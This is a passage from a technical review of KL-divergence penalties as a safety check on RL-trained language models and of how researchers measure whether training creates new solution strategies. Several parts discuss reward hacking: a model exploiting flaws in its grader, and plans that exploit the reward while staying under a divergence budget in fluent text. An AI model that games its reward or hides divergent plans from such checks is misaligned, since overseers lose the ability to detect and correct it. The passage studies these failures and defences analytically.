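Anyone who opened one of these transcripts would notice the silence at once, so the experiment doesn't show that an unusual plan can go unnoticed in fluent, varied prose at the same low divergence. A commenter replying to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* predicts that it can. The commenter argues that the penalty keeps sentences natural but barely constrains long-term plans, so a model could write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to blatant exploitation of the reward. The commenter bases this on intuition and gives no data.

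The theorem applies only loosely to the experiment. Mixtral is not a Solomonoff inductor, and Cohen and colleagues call relying on this idealisation the main limitation of their negative results. They defend it partly by citing arguments that neural networks also favour short programs. The experiment also has no unprecedented event to trigger the switch. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it maximises reward, so they don't count the experiment as evidence that high-reward policies are generally simple.

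The optimiser was also weak, since a single trained layer chose the teacher's tokens from Mixtral's internal activations. A newer base model might predict teachers' behaviour better, in which case silence would add more divergence. It might also pick up a pattern from fewer examples, so that continued silence would start adding less divergence sooner. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer model, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

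In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as trained with a KL penalty towards a base model. Lambert reports that several recent recipes for training agents have dropped this penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. Developers can still measure the divergence of such models, but no explicit penalty keeps it small.

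A heavy enough penalty can still prevent bad behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in its grader and did so 49.8% of the time under the training prompt. Increasing the penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also blocked most of the useful learning.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows that if the average divergence over a set of prompts is κ nats, the rate of unsafe answers to those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2). At 0.02 nats, this is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats it reaches 100 points, so the bound gives no guarantee for budgets of 10 and 20 nats. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt on which developers measured the divergence, so small values logged during training don't limit unsafe answers in ordinary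 chat if the chat prompts have a different format.

### A pessimistic imitator, and what it costs

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of taking ratios, doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, an optimiser increases the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least guarantees that anything with zero probability under the imitator stays at zero.

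They propose changing the imitator to a design from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator keeps a set of still-plausible models of the people it imitates, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three plausible models give "check the copy" probabilities of 1, 0.999 and 0.8, and "delete the originals" probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator then checks the copy with probability 0.8, deletes the originals with probability 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

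The pessimistic imitator changes the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". A suitable threshold makes it very likely that the plausible set contains the true model of the people. If it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. Divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second.

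Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. The imitator also needs people to remain available to help. The probability that it asks them for help falls towards zero over time, though the proof allows it to fall slowly.

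The remedy also blocks good ideas that the people would never have had. In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another pointed out that we can sensibly reward winning at chess or curing malaria even when some of the steps make no sense to us. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

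The same discussion suggests that a text should look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary, which is closer to measuring strategy. By the data-processing inequality, summaries can't diverge from the base model more than the full texts do, so a separate check on summaries would add something only if its limit were tighter than the one on full texts. It would also still compare the text with the base model, not with people.

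A later paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), instead builds the pessimism into the agent's beliefs about its rewards. The agent usually earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible. In an unprecedented situation it can't rule out this loss, so its expected reward drops and a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes a given event E before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the number of bits needed to describe the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit therefore doubles the required L. The agent is not computable, the paper reports no experiments, and the agent avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

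*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the pessimism into the reward model by training it to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Training with this reward model worked better without a KL penalty, whereas training with an ordinary learned reward worked much better with one.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a version that runs on existing models. The algorithm draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are fairly high. After a set number of rejections, it returns nothing. In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the algorithm returned no picture containing the number for any of 30 prompts. However, the other two sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues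 warn that separately trained language models may agree so little on long texts that the algorithm would almost always return nothing.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is a practical counterpart to the advice to limit total divergence. It keeps a language model close to a smaller one trained only on openly licensed text, so that the larger model copies less copyrighted material. The method sets a divergence budget for the whole output, releases it gradually, and carries forward whatever the model doesn't use. With 20 nats over 256 tokens, a switch that used 10 nats at a single token couldn't happen before about token 128. This would delay a change like the teacher's but not prevent it. He, Hayase and colleagues tested the method on copying, not against a model trained to exploit the budget.

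## Likelihood and solution routes in models trained by reinforcement learning

A model trained by reinforcement learning is easier to compare with its starting point, the base model, than most search systems are with theirs. Anyone who has both models can score the trained model's answers under the base model, or sample both on the same question and compare their methods. Researchers have done both, mostly with models rewarded for mathematics answers or programs that a computer can check, to learn whether this training teaches new reasoning or only *sharpens* the base model, making it produce solutions it could already find more often. Studies of likelihood have mostly supported sharpening, but a recent study of methods found that trained models used some that were missing from the base model's samples.

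### Trained answers are likely text

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled answers to two problems from the 2024 AIME. For each problem, they took 16 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, then computed each answer's perplexity under the base model. The perplexities of the trained model's answers matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model assigned them a higher average probability per token than it did to many of its own.

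Karan and Du found the same pattern on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They scored answers by average log-likelihood per token under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the trained model's answers clustered tightly at the highest-likelihood peak.

They also tested how much of the benefit of training comes from favouring likely text. Their sampler draws each text with a probability approximately proportional to B(y)⁴, so a text that is twice as likely under the base model is about 16 times as likely to be drawn. It repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random position onwards and uses the base model's likelihoods to decide whether to keep each change. It involves no training and never checks an answer. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the sampler scored 57.3% and the trained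 model, whose reinforcement learning used only mathematics, scored 53.7%.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, tracked perplexity during training. The trained model's answers became steadily more likely under the base model, while the base model's own answers, including correct ones, became less likely under the trained model. They attribute this to the model learning from its own samples. An answer must be sampled before it can earn a reward, and more likely answers have more influence on each update. If every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

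### From likely text to "no new reasoning"

Yue and colleagues conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained model already exist in the base model, meaning that the base model produces them in a practical number of samples. Without that limit, the claim would be hard to dispute, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. They acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries.

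Much of Yue and colleagues' evidence comes from *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one valid argument for 24 of them.

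Pass@k shows which problems a model can solve, but it treats every correct solution to a problem as the same strategy. A base model that solves a problem by trying every case gets the same credit as a trained model that solves it by algebra.

The perplexity results could fill this gap only if new reasoning usually had high perplexity. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) hypothesize that answers using newly discovered ways of reasoning should be high-perplexity outliers under the base model. Their training method changes the distribution towards which the KL penalty pulls the model, which reduces the penalty for exploring less likely text. They sampled 64 answers from each model on two AIME geometry problems. All three versions of their method produced more high-perplexity answers than ordinary reinforcement learning did, which they took as a sign that the method preserves rare ways of reasoning.

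The same paper gives reasons to doubt this reading. It reports that surprisal mostly responds to rare wording, such as unusual phrases or numerical expressions, and can be high even when the reasoning hasn't changed. One of the three versions encourages uncommon tokens, and another adds random noise. Both would likely produce odder text even without new reasoning.

Lee, Kang and Hwang also looked for methods more directly by searching correct AIME solutions for phrases such as "assume for contradiction". Proofs by contradiction made up 3.3% of solutions from the third version, compared with 0.8% after ordinary training and 0.7% for the base model. This is better evidence of a change in method, although a keyword search is crude. They don't report the perplexity of these proofs, so the result doesn't test the hypothesis.

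A theorem they quote from earlier work has a similar limitation, because it constrains the probability of complete texts, not of strategies. Under the theorem, if the trained model gives a correct text a probability above some small threshold, the base model must already have given that text a probability above the same threshold.

The assumption can also fail because training makes the wording more predictable throughout. The trained model's answers in Karan and Du's experiment averaged 671 tokens, so a drop of 0.1 bits per token would offset three decisions of 20 bits each. The perplexity results show only that these models had not started writing long passages that the base model predicts poorly.

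A model's usual method can also change while its answers become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in prose. Nguyen and colleagues found that code became steadily rarer on Minerva during training until prose dominated, even though code had been more accurate there at the start. Both methods were common in the base model, so neither was new, but perplexity alone would not have revealed the switch.

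### Routes missing from the base samples

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare solution methods directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then drew 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They call the strategy an answer uses to reach its conclusion a *route*. Two routes count as different if they represent the problem differently or rest on different main ideas. Differences in notation, in arithmetic mistakes or in whether the work is done by hand or in code don't count.

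They used a language model to describe the method in each answer. They then had it group the descriptions for each question, without showing it which model had written which answer. Another model checked the descriptions and groups. Labels like these can be wrong, and mistakenly splitting one route into two could create a route that only appears new.

The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model, with the largest drops on programming questions. The 95% confidence interval for the decrease runs from 0.38 to 0.78. But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, took a route that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

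One of these questions asks for every place in a text where one pattern occurs within a distance k of another. All 16 of the base model's answers compare pairs of positions directly, as do 5 of the trained model's. The trained model's other 11 answers use binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list of positions to narrow the search.

This difference is very unlikely to be luck. If both models were equally likely to use binary search, the probability that all 11 uses would come from the trained model would be about 1 in 30,000. Even if Cheng and colleagues picked the most striking of their 240 questions, luck would be a poor explanation.

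The size of the change is much less certain. As calculated earlier, zero uses in 16 samples are consistent with a rate of up to 17%, and a rise from 17% to 11 in 16 is a change of only 2 bits. The counts are also consistent with a rise from one in a million, which would be about 19 bits. The base model can already use the technique. On another programming question, about finding the closest values in a list that are at least x places apart, 8 of its 16 answers use binary search, and all 16 do after training.

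Even without further training, a 17th answer from the base model would sometimes use a route missing from the other 16. The probability of this is the expected number of routes that appear exactly once among 17 answers, divided by 17. With one such route per question on average, it would be about 6%. Reaching 12.7% would require about 2.2 such routes per question, out of only three or so in total. That seems high, so training probably accounts for part of the 12.7%. A second batch of base answers would show how much, but Cheng and colleagues describe no such control.

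The sampling settings make a route's absence from the samples even harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways, with probabilities of 96% and 4%. The 4% option would never appear, however many samples we drew. The 17% limit therefore applies only to the base model with these settings, and a route that never appears could still have a noticeable probability without them.

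Their pass@k results also complicate the claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. With 1,024 tries per problem, the trained model solved two fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than the base model, but two more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved rose from 34% to 51%. That increase could happen without new strategies, because making a rare but valid strategy more common also helps a model solve more problems in a fixed number of tries.

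### An agent measured both ways

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) apply both kinds of measure to the same trained model. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching a collection of ten paragraphs. The hardest questions need two searches, and the second depends on the result of the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who directed the film. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning and another by *supervised fine-tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples. They used the same 200 questions for both.

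The researchers took 200 successful runs from the agent trained by reinforcement learning and scored them under the base model. The perplexity was 2.07 on search queries and 3.08 on the agent's reasoning and answers. They infer that the agent is novel in how it reasons about search results, not in what it searches for. However, they don't report the same figures for the base model's own runs. Search queries often repeat names from the question, so they may be easier to predict than reasoning for any agent, including the base model.

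Their other measure is a *novelty fraction*. They sampled 64 runs per question from each model and listed each run's search queries in order. The novelty fraction is the share of a model's lists that match none of the base model's lists for the same question. It was 83.9% after reinforcement learning and 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

These percentages are much higher than the 12.7% in the route study, largely because the rule for counting two strategies as the same is much stricter. Two lists must match exactly, apart from capital letters, spacing and surrounding punctuation. Searches for "Film X director" and "director of Film X" would count as different strategies, so the novelty fraction partly measures wording.

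The base model would also look novel by this standard. Its 64 runs contained 40.1 different lists per question on average, so at least 16 of those lists must have appeared only once. We can therefore estimate that between a quarter and 60% of new runs from the base model would produce a list missing from the original 64. The share would probably be higher if each distinct list counted only once. The 83.9% may well exceed this baseline, but Zhai and colleagues report no second batch of base-model runs to compare it with.

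The result for supervised fine-tuning may reflect a change in wording. The worked examples search for the exact titles of the relevant paragraphs, so a model that imitates them would word its queries differently even if it followed the same two-step plan. Although this agent moved furthest from the base model by this measure, it was the most repetitive, with 14.7 different lists per question, compared with 45.5 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning. It also solved the fewest of the 100 two-step questions, 73, compared with 77 for the base model and 81 after reinforcement learning.

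Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, because the trained agent solved five two-step questions that the base model failed in all 64 tries, while the reverse happened only once. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Failing 64 times is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%, so the base model might still solve these questions with more tries. On the five questions, the trained agent's opening search was nearly the same as the base model's, but it used the result differently. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the base model already had.

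The KL divergence from the base model, estimated in their training logs at roughly 4 to 15 nats per run, bears more directly on strategy probability. By the bound on total divergence, a strategy that the agent always used would need a probability under the base model of at least 1 in 55 if the divergence were 4 nats, but only 1 in 3.3 million if it were 15. A divergence of 4 nats would therefore rule out a strategy that was nearly impossible for the base model, while 15 nats would not. Both values are averages over training questions, and the estimate caps extreme values at individual tokens, so the divergence on a particular question could be larger.

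### Whether the findings conflict

The results are compatible because they describe different things, wording and choice of method. The likelihood studies show that the wording of trained models' answers is predictable to the base model. The route study shows that the mix of methods changes, and that some methods absent from 16 samples become common. Both could be true of the same answer. For example, a short, standard piece of binary-search code might well have a lower perplexity than a rambling comparison of every pair.

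Sharpening can even make a rare strategy common. Suppose strategy A has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and only one possible wording, while strategy B has the remaining probability, spread evenly over a million wordings. A's single text is about 1,000 times as likely as any one of B's. If a sampler draws texts in proportion to the square of their probability, A and B become equally likely. With the fourth power, which Karan and Du used, A becomes about a million times as likely as B. Favouring likely text has then raised A from 0.1% to near certainty and lowered the perplexity of the answers. These numbers are extreme, but a compact textbook method plausibly has fewer wordings than an improvised one.

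Removing only the wrong answers is usually more conservative. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) define an ideal training target that removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. If the base model solves a question half the time, this target can at most double the probability of any strategy. But if the base model solves it one time in a million, always by the same strategy, the target makes that strategy certain. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning falls short of this target because its objective barely penalises a model for dropping some correct answers. This fits the fall in the number of routes per question.

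Training can also make a strategy more common on one question by rewarding it on others. This probably happened in the binary-search example, since that model trained only on mathematics and the question was about programming. Cheng and colleagues analyse such transfer in a simplified model with a fixed library of strategies, where training multiplies a strategy's weight on a new question by its growth factor on each training question, raised to a power that reflects how similar the two questions are. If training doubles a strategy's probability on 200 questions, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the new one, its weight on the new question grows by a factor of 2^(0.1 × 200), or 2²⁰, which is about a million.

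Learning such a strategy directly would be much harder. Cheng and colleagues' training run had 200 steps, each with 512 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 1.6 million answers. A strategy whose probability stayed at one in a million on every question would appear only once or twice in the run. Transfer could make it common on a question where the model had never tried it. In the simplified model, training still "only reweights" strategies that the base model already has. That description applies whether a strategy becomes twice as likely or a million times as likely, so we can't infer from it whether the strategy would have appeared in a practical number of base samples.

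None of these studies measures both the likelihood and the route of the same answers. Zhai and colleagues come closest, but they report perplexity only for successful runs and don't compare it between runs with new query lists and runs with familiar ones.

Someone could test the hypothesis in *SAGE* directly by scoring all 3,840 of the trained model's answers in Cheng and colleagues' data under the base model. If the hypothesis is right, the 487 answers with missing routes should have higher perplexity than other answers to the same questions. For the pass@k tests, Cheng and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers per problem from the base model on five of the six benchmarks in the route study. Labelling the routes in those answers would lower the upper limit on the probability of a route that never appears from 17% to about 0.3%, although the same top-p setting would still hide some unlikely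 routes. The binary-search question comes from the sixth benchmark, so it would need new samples.

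## Word overlap and embedding distance tested against human judgement

Sorting a large sample of answers into routes is slow and expensive because it takes a person or a capable language model, so many studies instead use formulas that reduce the difference between two texts, or the variety in a set of them, to a single number. For this number to be useful in detecting new strategies, it should be large when the strategies differ and small when only the wording does. Studies that compared these formulas with people's judgements found that the formulas do badly on mathematics and somewhat better on open-ended tasks, where different ideas usually need different words.

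### Five measures

*N-gram overlap* compares the runs of n consecutive words in two texts. For pairs of words, or bigrams, a common distance is

d = 1 − (bigrams in both texts) / (different bigrams in either text).

The two archive plans, one of which deletes the originals before checking the copy, have 12 bigrams each. They share 10 and have 14 distinct bigrams between them, so their distance is 1 − 10/14, or 0.29. A paraphrase of the safe plan might read, "Transfer all files to the replacement machine, verify the transfer, then erase the old versions." It shares only "to the" with the original, so the distance is 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. By this measure, the paraphrase is over three times as far from the safe plan as the dangerous plan is. BLEU, a score best known from machine translation, also counts shared runs of words and has the same weakness.

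*Embedding distance* relies on a neural network that converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual formula is cosine distance,

d = 1 − (a·b) / (|a||b|).

For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. Vectors at right angles have a distance of 1.

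A *distinct-equation count* divides the number of different equations in a set of solutions by the total number of equations. Suppose two solutions both use the quadratic formula. One contains x = (5 ± √(25 − 24))/2 and x = (5 ± 1)/2, and the other contains only x = (5 ± 1)/2, so the score is 2/3. Rewriting the second solution's equation as 2x = 5 ± 1 raises the score to 1 without changing the method, unless the program recognises equivalent equations.

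*Step-level embedding distance* tries to remove such details first. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, argue that one embedding of a long solution mixes its strategy with its arithmetic and writing style. They have a language model summarise each solution as a short list of steps, then embed every step separately. Each step in the shorter list is paired with its closest match in the longer one, and the score is the average distance:

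D = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where a₁ to aₘ are the steps of the shorter list and the bⱼ are those of the longer. If three steps have closest matches at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the score is 0.2.

The matching deliberately ignores the order of the steps and anything extra in the longer solution, so that a more detailed version of the same argument scores close to zero. This could be a serious flaw for plans. The two archive plans consist of the same three steps, so their distance would be about zero. The distance between the safe plan and a longer one that adds the step "disable the backups" would also be about zero.

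*Semantic entropy* measures the variety of ideas in a model's samples. Other researchers introduced it to detect false answers, and Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, adapt it to measure creativity. They sample ten versions of the next step in a solution and put two versions in the same cluster if each implies the other, according to a small *entailment model*. The entropy is

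H = −Σ P(c) log P(c),

where P(c) is cluster c's share of the samples' total probability. If ten equally likely samples split evenly into two clusters, H is 1 bit, and if they all fall into one cluster, it is 0.

P(c) resembles a strategy probability because it adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same idea. But Tan and colleagues replace each text's total log-probability with its average per token, so that long texts don't get less weight. This gives the samples fairly similar weights even when their true probabilities differ enormously, so the result mostly reflects how many clusters there are and how many samples each contains.

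### Where the measures fail in mathematics

Lee and colleagues tested bigram and cosine distance against human labels of whether two solutions used the same approach. The test set had 80 pairs of solutions from 20 competition problems. Each problem had two same-approach pairs and two different-approach pairs, according to the researchers' own initial labels. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs. Their agreement averaged 80% across subjects, but it was 91% for algebra and only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves. The labels are therefore a rather uncertain standard for judging a metric on geometry and counting problems.

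Both metrics sometimes rated solutions that used the same method as far apart and solutions that used different methods as close together. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with notation similar to the second's. The metrics rated the second solution as closer to the third than to the first.

Lee and colleagues identify two causes. One is *shared scaffolding*, the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as the restated problem, the setup and the formatting of the answer. For each word in a solution, they measured the share of correct solutions to the same problem that also contained it. The median across problems was 61.2%, which somewhat overstates the true scaffolding because it counts words like "the". But when they split the problems at the median, both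 metrics were much worse at separating approaches on the problems with more overlap.

The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing their approach, for example by turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. After even these small local changes, pairs that shared an approach were further apart than the original pairs that used different approaches. Changing the whole presentation as well, say from a wordy explanation to a compact one, added little further distance.

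### Two approaches against three

A larger test used 469 problems that each had at least three workable approaches. Lee and colleagues checked a language model's judgements against the human labels, then used the model to sort correct solutions by approach. They built pairs of four-solution sets in which one set covered one more approach than the other, and counted how often each metric scored the set with more approaches higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

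The metrics did well at distinguishing sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. The same pattern appeared with four other embedding models, with sets of six solutions, and on OlympiadBench, a harder collection of problems. Lee and colleagues conclude that the metrics can detect whether a set has any variety in approach but are less reliable for finer differences.

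Some of that drop comes from how the number of mixed pairs grows as approaches are added. Four solutions form six pairs. If all four solutions use the same approach, no pair mixes approaches, but if they split evenly between two approaches, four pairs do. With three approaches the count is five, and with four it is six. For metrics that average the distance over all pairs, the signal at the harder levels is therefore only a quarter as large, so even a decent metric with some noise would do worse there.

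A separate test avoids this problem by comparing single pairs, which is also closer to asking whether one solution differs from another. It checked whether each metric gave a larger distance to a pair of solutions with different approaches than to a pair with the same approach. The metrics did about as well as they had at distinguishing one approach from two, but their success varied a lot from problem to problem. Cosine distance was the weakest for solutions from all three models tested. Bigram distance was the strongest for two of them, and the step-level measure did no better than bigrams even though it uses summaries and embeddings.

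Ju and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for their measure. For each of 100 problems, they used several methods to pick the two most different solutions, and a language model judged whether the strategies differed. It judged them different for 27% of the pairs picked at random, 40% of those picked using embeddings of the full text, 48% using embeddings of a summary and 53% using the step-level measure. With 100 problems, the 5-point lead over summaries could easily be due to chance. Ju and colleagues also did not test bigrams, and they used longer solutions, where summarising may help more.

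Their labels are another source of doubt. They drew the 100 problems from a larger pool, and another language-model check of that pool had found that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy for 58% of problems. At that rate, only about 42 of the 100 problems would have a pair of solutions with different strategies, yet such a pair was reported found in 53. The two checks probably used different criteria for what counts as a different strategy.

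### When the measure becomes a reward

A flawed measure can be useful if its mistakes are random, but training on it selects for those mistakes.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a training method that adds a diversity bonus to the usual reward for correct answers. One version uses *textual diversity*, which is 1 minus an answer's average BLEU similarity to the others in its group. Another uses *equation diversity*, the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others. The bonus applies only to correct answers. When the researchers also gave it to wrong ones, answers became extremely long and accuracy collapsed. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

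With the restriction in place, DIVER beat the best competing method by about a point in average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also report that a language model ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of comparisons, which they take as evidence that the gains are not just surface variation. But the model judged completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, so its rankings measure the solutions' quality, not whether they use different methods.

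To test the methods directly, Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with DIVER, with DQO and, for comparison, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using a reward for correctness alone. DQO rewards variety in embeddings, and its reward is based on the determinant of the matrix of similarities between a group's answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it rises from 0.19 to 0.75 as similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Lee and colleagues then estimated *approach coverage*, the average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions to a problem.

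| Training | Extra reward | Coverage, 3B model (average of three runs) | Coverage, 7B model (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | None | 1.71 | 1.76 |
| DQO | Embedding diversity | 1.69 | 1.51 |
| DIVER | Textual diversity | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| DIVER | Equation diversity | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish the trained models from one another, but all of them were far below the base model. The diversity rewards did not preserve the variety of approaches, although DIVER maintained the textual and equation diversity it rewarded.

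To find out where the textual diversity came from, Lee and colleagues split it as

TD = αW + (1 − α)A,

where α is the share of pairs that use the same approach, W is their average distance, and A is the average distance between solutions that use different approaches. Between training steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the increase in TD came from a rise in W. The model was finding more ways to write up the same approach.

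That percentage depends partly on α. If 80% of pairs used the same approach, W would account for 80% of the gain even if W and A rose equally. The figure therefore shows that the model could earn most of the bonus without finding new approaches, but not that training changed only same-approach pairs. Equation diversity gives clearer evidence, since it rose sharply in sets of solutions with one approach and stayed roughly level in sets that mixed two.

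### Better results on open-ended tasks

Tan and colleagues found closer agreement with people on MacGyver problems, which ask for unconventional uses of everyday objects. For 50 problems, three annotators compared solutions from three models in pairs and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. The researchers measured agreement with the majority choice using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Semantic entropy scored 0.56, cosine similarity 0.49, and three measures of word variety between 0.34 and 0.37.

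Semantic entropy's lead over cosine similarity is less secure than the lead both have over word counts. The test included only 150 comparisons, and a different version of semantic entropy scored 0.48. That version averaged the entropy over five solution paths per model, the same paths the annotators had read, so one might have expected it to agree with them better.

The clustering is also rough. The entailment model matched people's labels on 78.1% of 55 test pairs, and the researchers chose it because it scored best on those pairs. Average semantic entropy for the 14 models on the MacGyver problems ranged only from 1.96 to 2.19. If the logarithms are natural, ten equally weighted samples in ten separate clusters would score 2.30, so the models' samples were spread over the equivalent of seven to nine clusters. The models may have had that many ideas for a single step, but the clustering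 rule may also have inflated the count, because it requires each text to imply the other and so separates a detailed version of an idea from a brief one.

For questions with short answers, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of outputs they had labelled as equivalent or different under their rule about what benefits a user. On 100 further pairs, it did better than the overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE, and better than BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words. They report its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another. At either accuracy, the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes, though *NOVELTYBENCH* uses it only for averages over many prompts.

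One of their examples shows why such tasks suit these measures. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers they print, while eight people named eight different cars. A different answer contains a different name, which is likely to change the embedding. Similarly, a MacGyver solution that uses a rope will be about different things from one that uses a balloon. But all correct solutions to a mathematics problem are about the same things and reach the same result. The approach may show only in how a few lines relate to each other, and an embedding of the whole text can easily fail to capture this.

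Even for open-ended tasks such as story writing, embedding distance can respond more to paraphrasing than to a change of plot. *GENIE* (2026) used language models to change one feature of a story, such as its plot or setting, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The researchers then measured how much each edit changed the story's average cosine distance from about 3,400 other stories. Changing the setting raised this distance by 0.81 standard deviations and changing the style by 0.68, but changing the plot raised it by only 0.22. Paraphrasing the story without changing its content had an effect of 0.45. The *NOVELTYBENCH* classifier, which was designed for shorter texts, reacted more to paraphrases than to any of the feature changes.

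A plan's strategy is arguably more like a story's plot than its setting. Strategy and plot both concern which events happen, in what order and why, and either can change while the people, places and objects stay the same. Embedding distance might therefore be large when a plan uses unusual equipment but small when it uses ordinary equipment in an unusual way.

Removing what solutions have in common may produce better embeddings for mathematics. Pradhan, Prihar and Ottmar (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Representations of Mathematical Solution Strategies*, studied an algebra game in which students might turn 11 + 55 + y + 89 + 45 into 100 + y + 100. They embedded the expression after each move and subtracted each embedding from the next. If an embedding is roughly the sum of a part for the problem and a part for the expression's current form, subtraction cancels the problem part and leaves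 the student's change. A second network then combined the changes into one vector per solution. Measures based on these vectors, including how unusual a student's solutions were, correlated with later test results. Pradhan and colleagues did not check the vectors against human labels of strategy, so it is unclear whether they separate approaches better than ordinary embeddings do.

### From a set of samples to one solution

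Most of these tests are about how much variety a set of samples contains, but someone checking a found solution wants to know how far that solution is from what the base model would do. High variety doesn't make any one solution new, as with counts of distinct outputs in a batch. Tan and colleagues do report correlations of 0.31 to 0.47 between a model's semantic entropy while solving a MacGyver problem and the novelty of its finished solution, as ranked by a language model. But they built each finished solution by taking the most likely continuation at every step, so the result provides little evidence about solutions that the base model would rarely produce.

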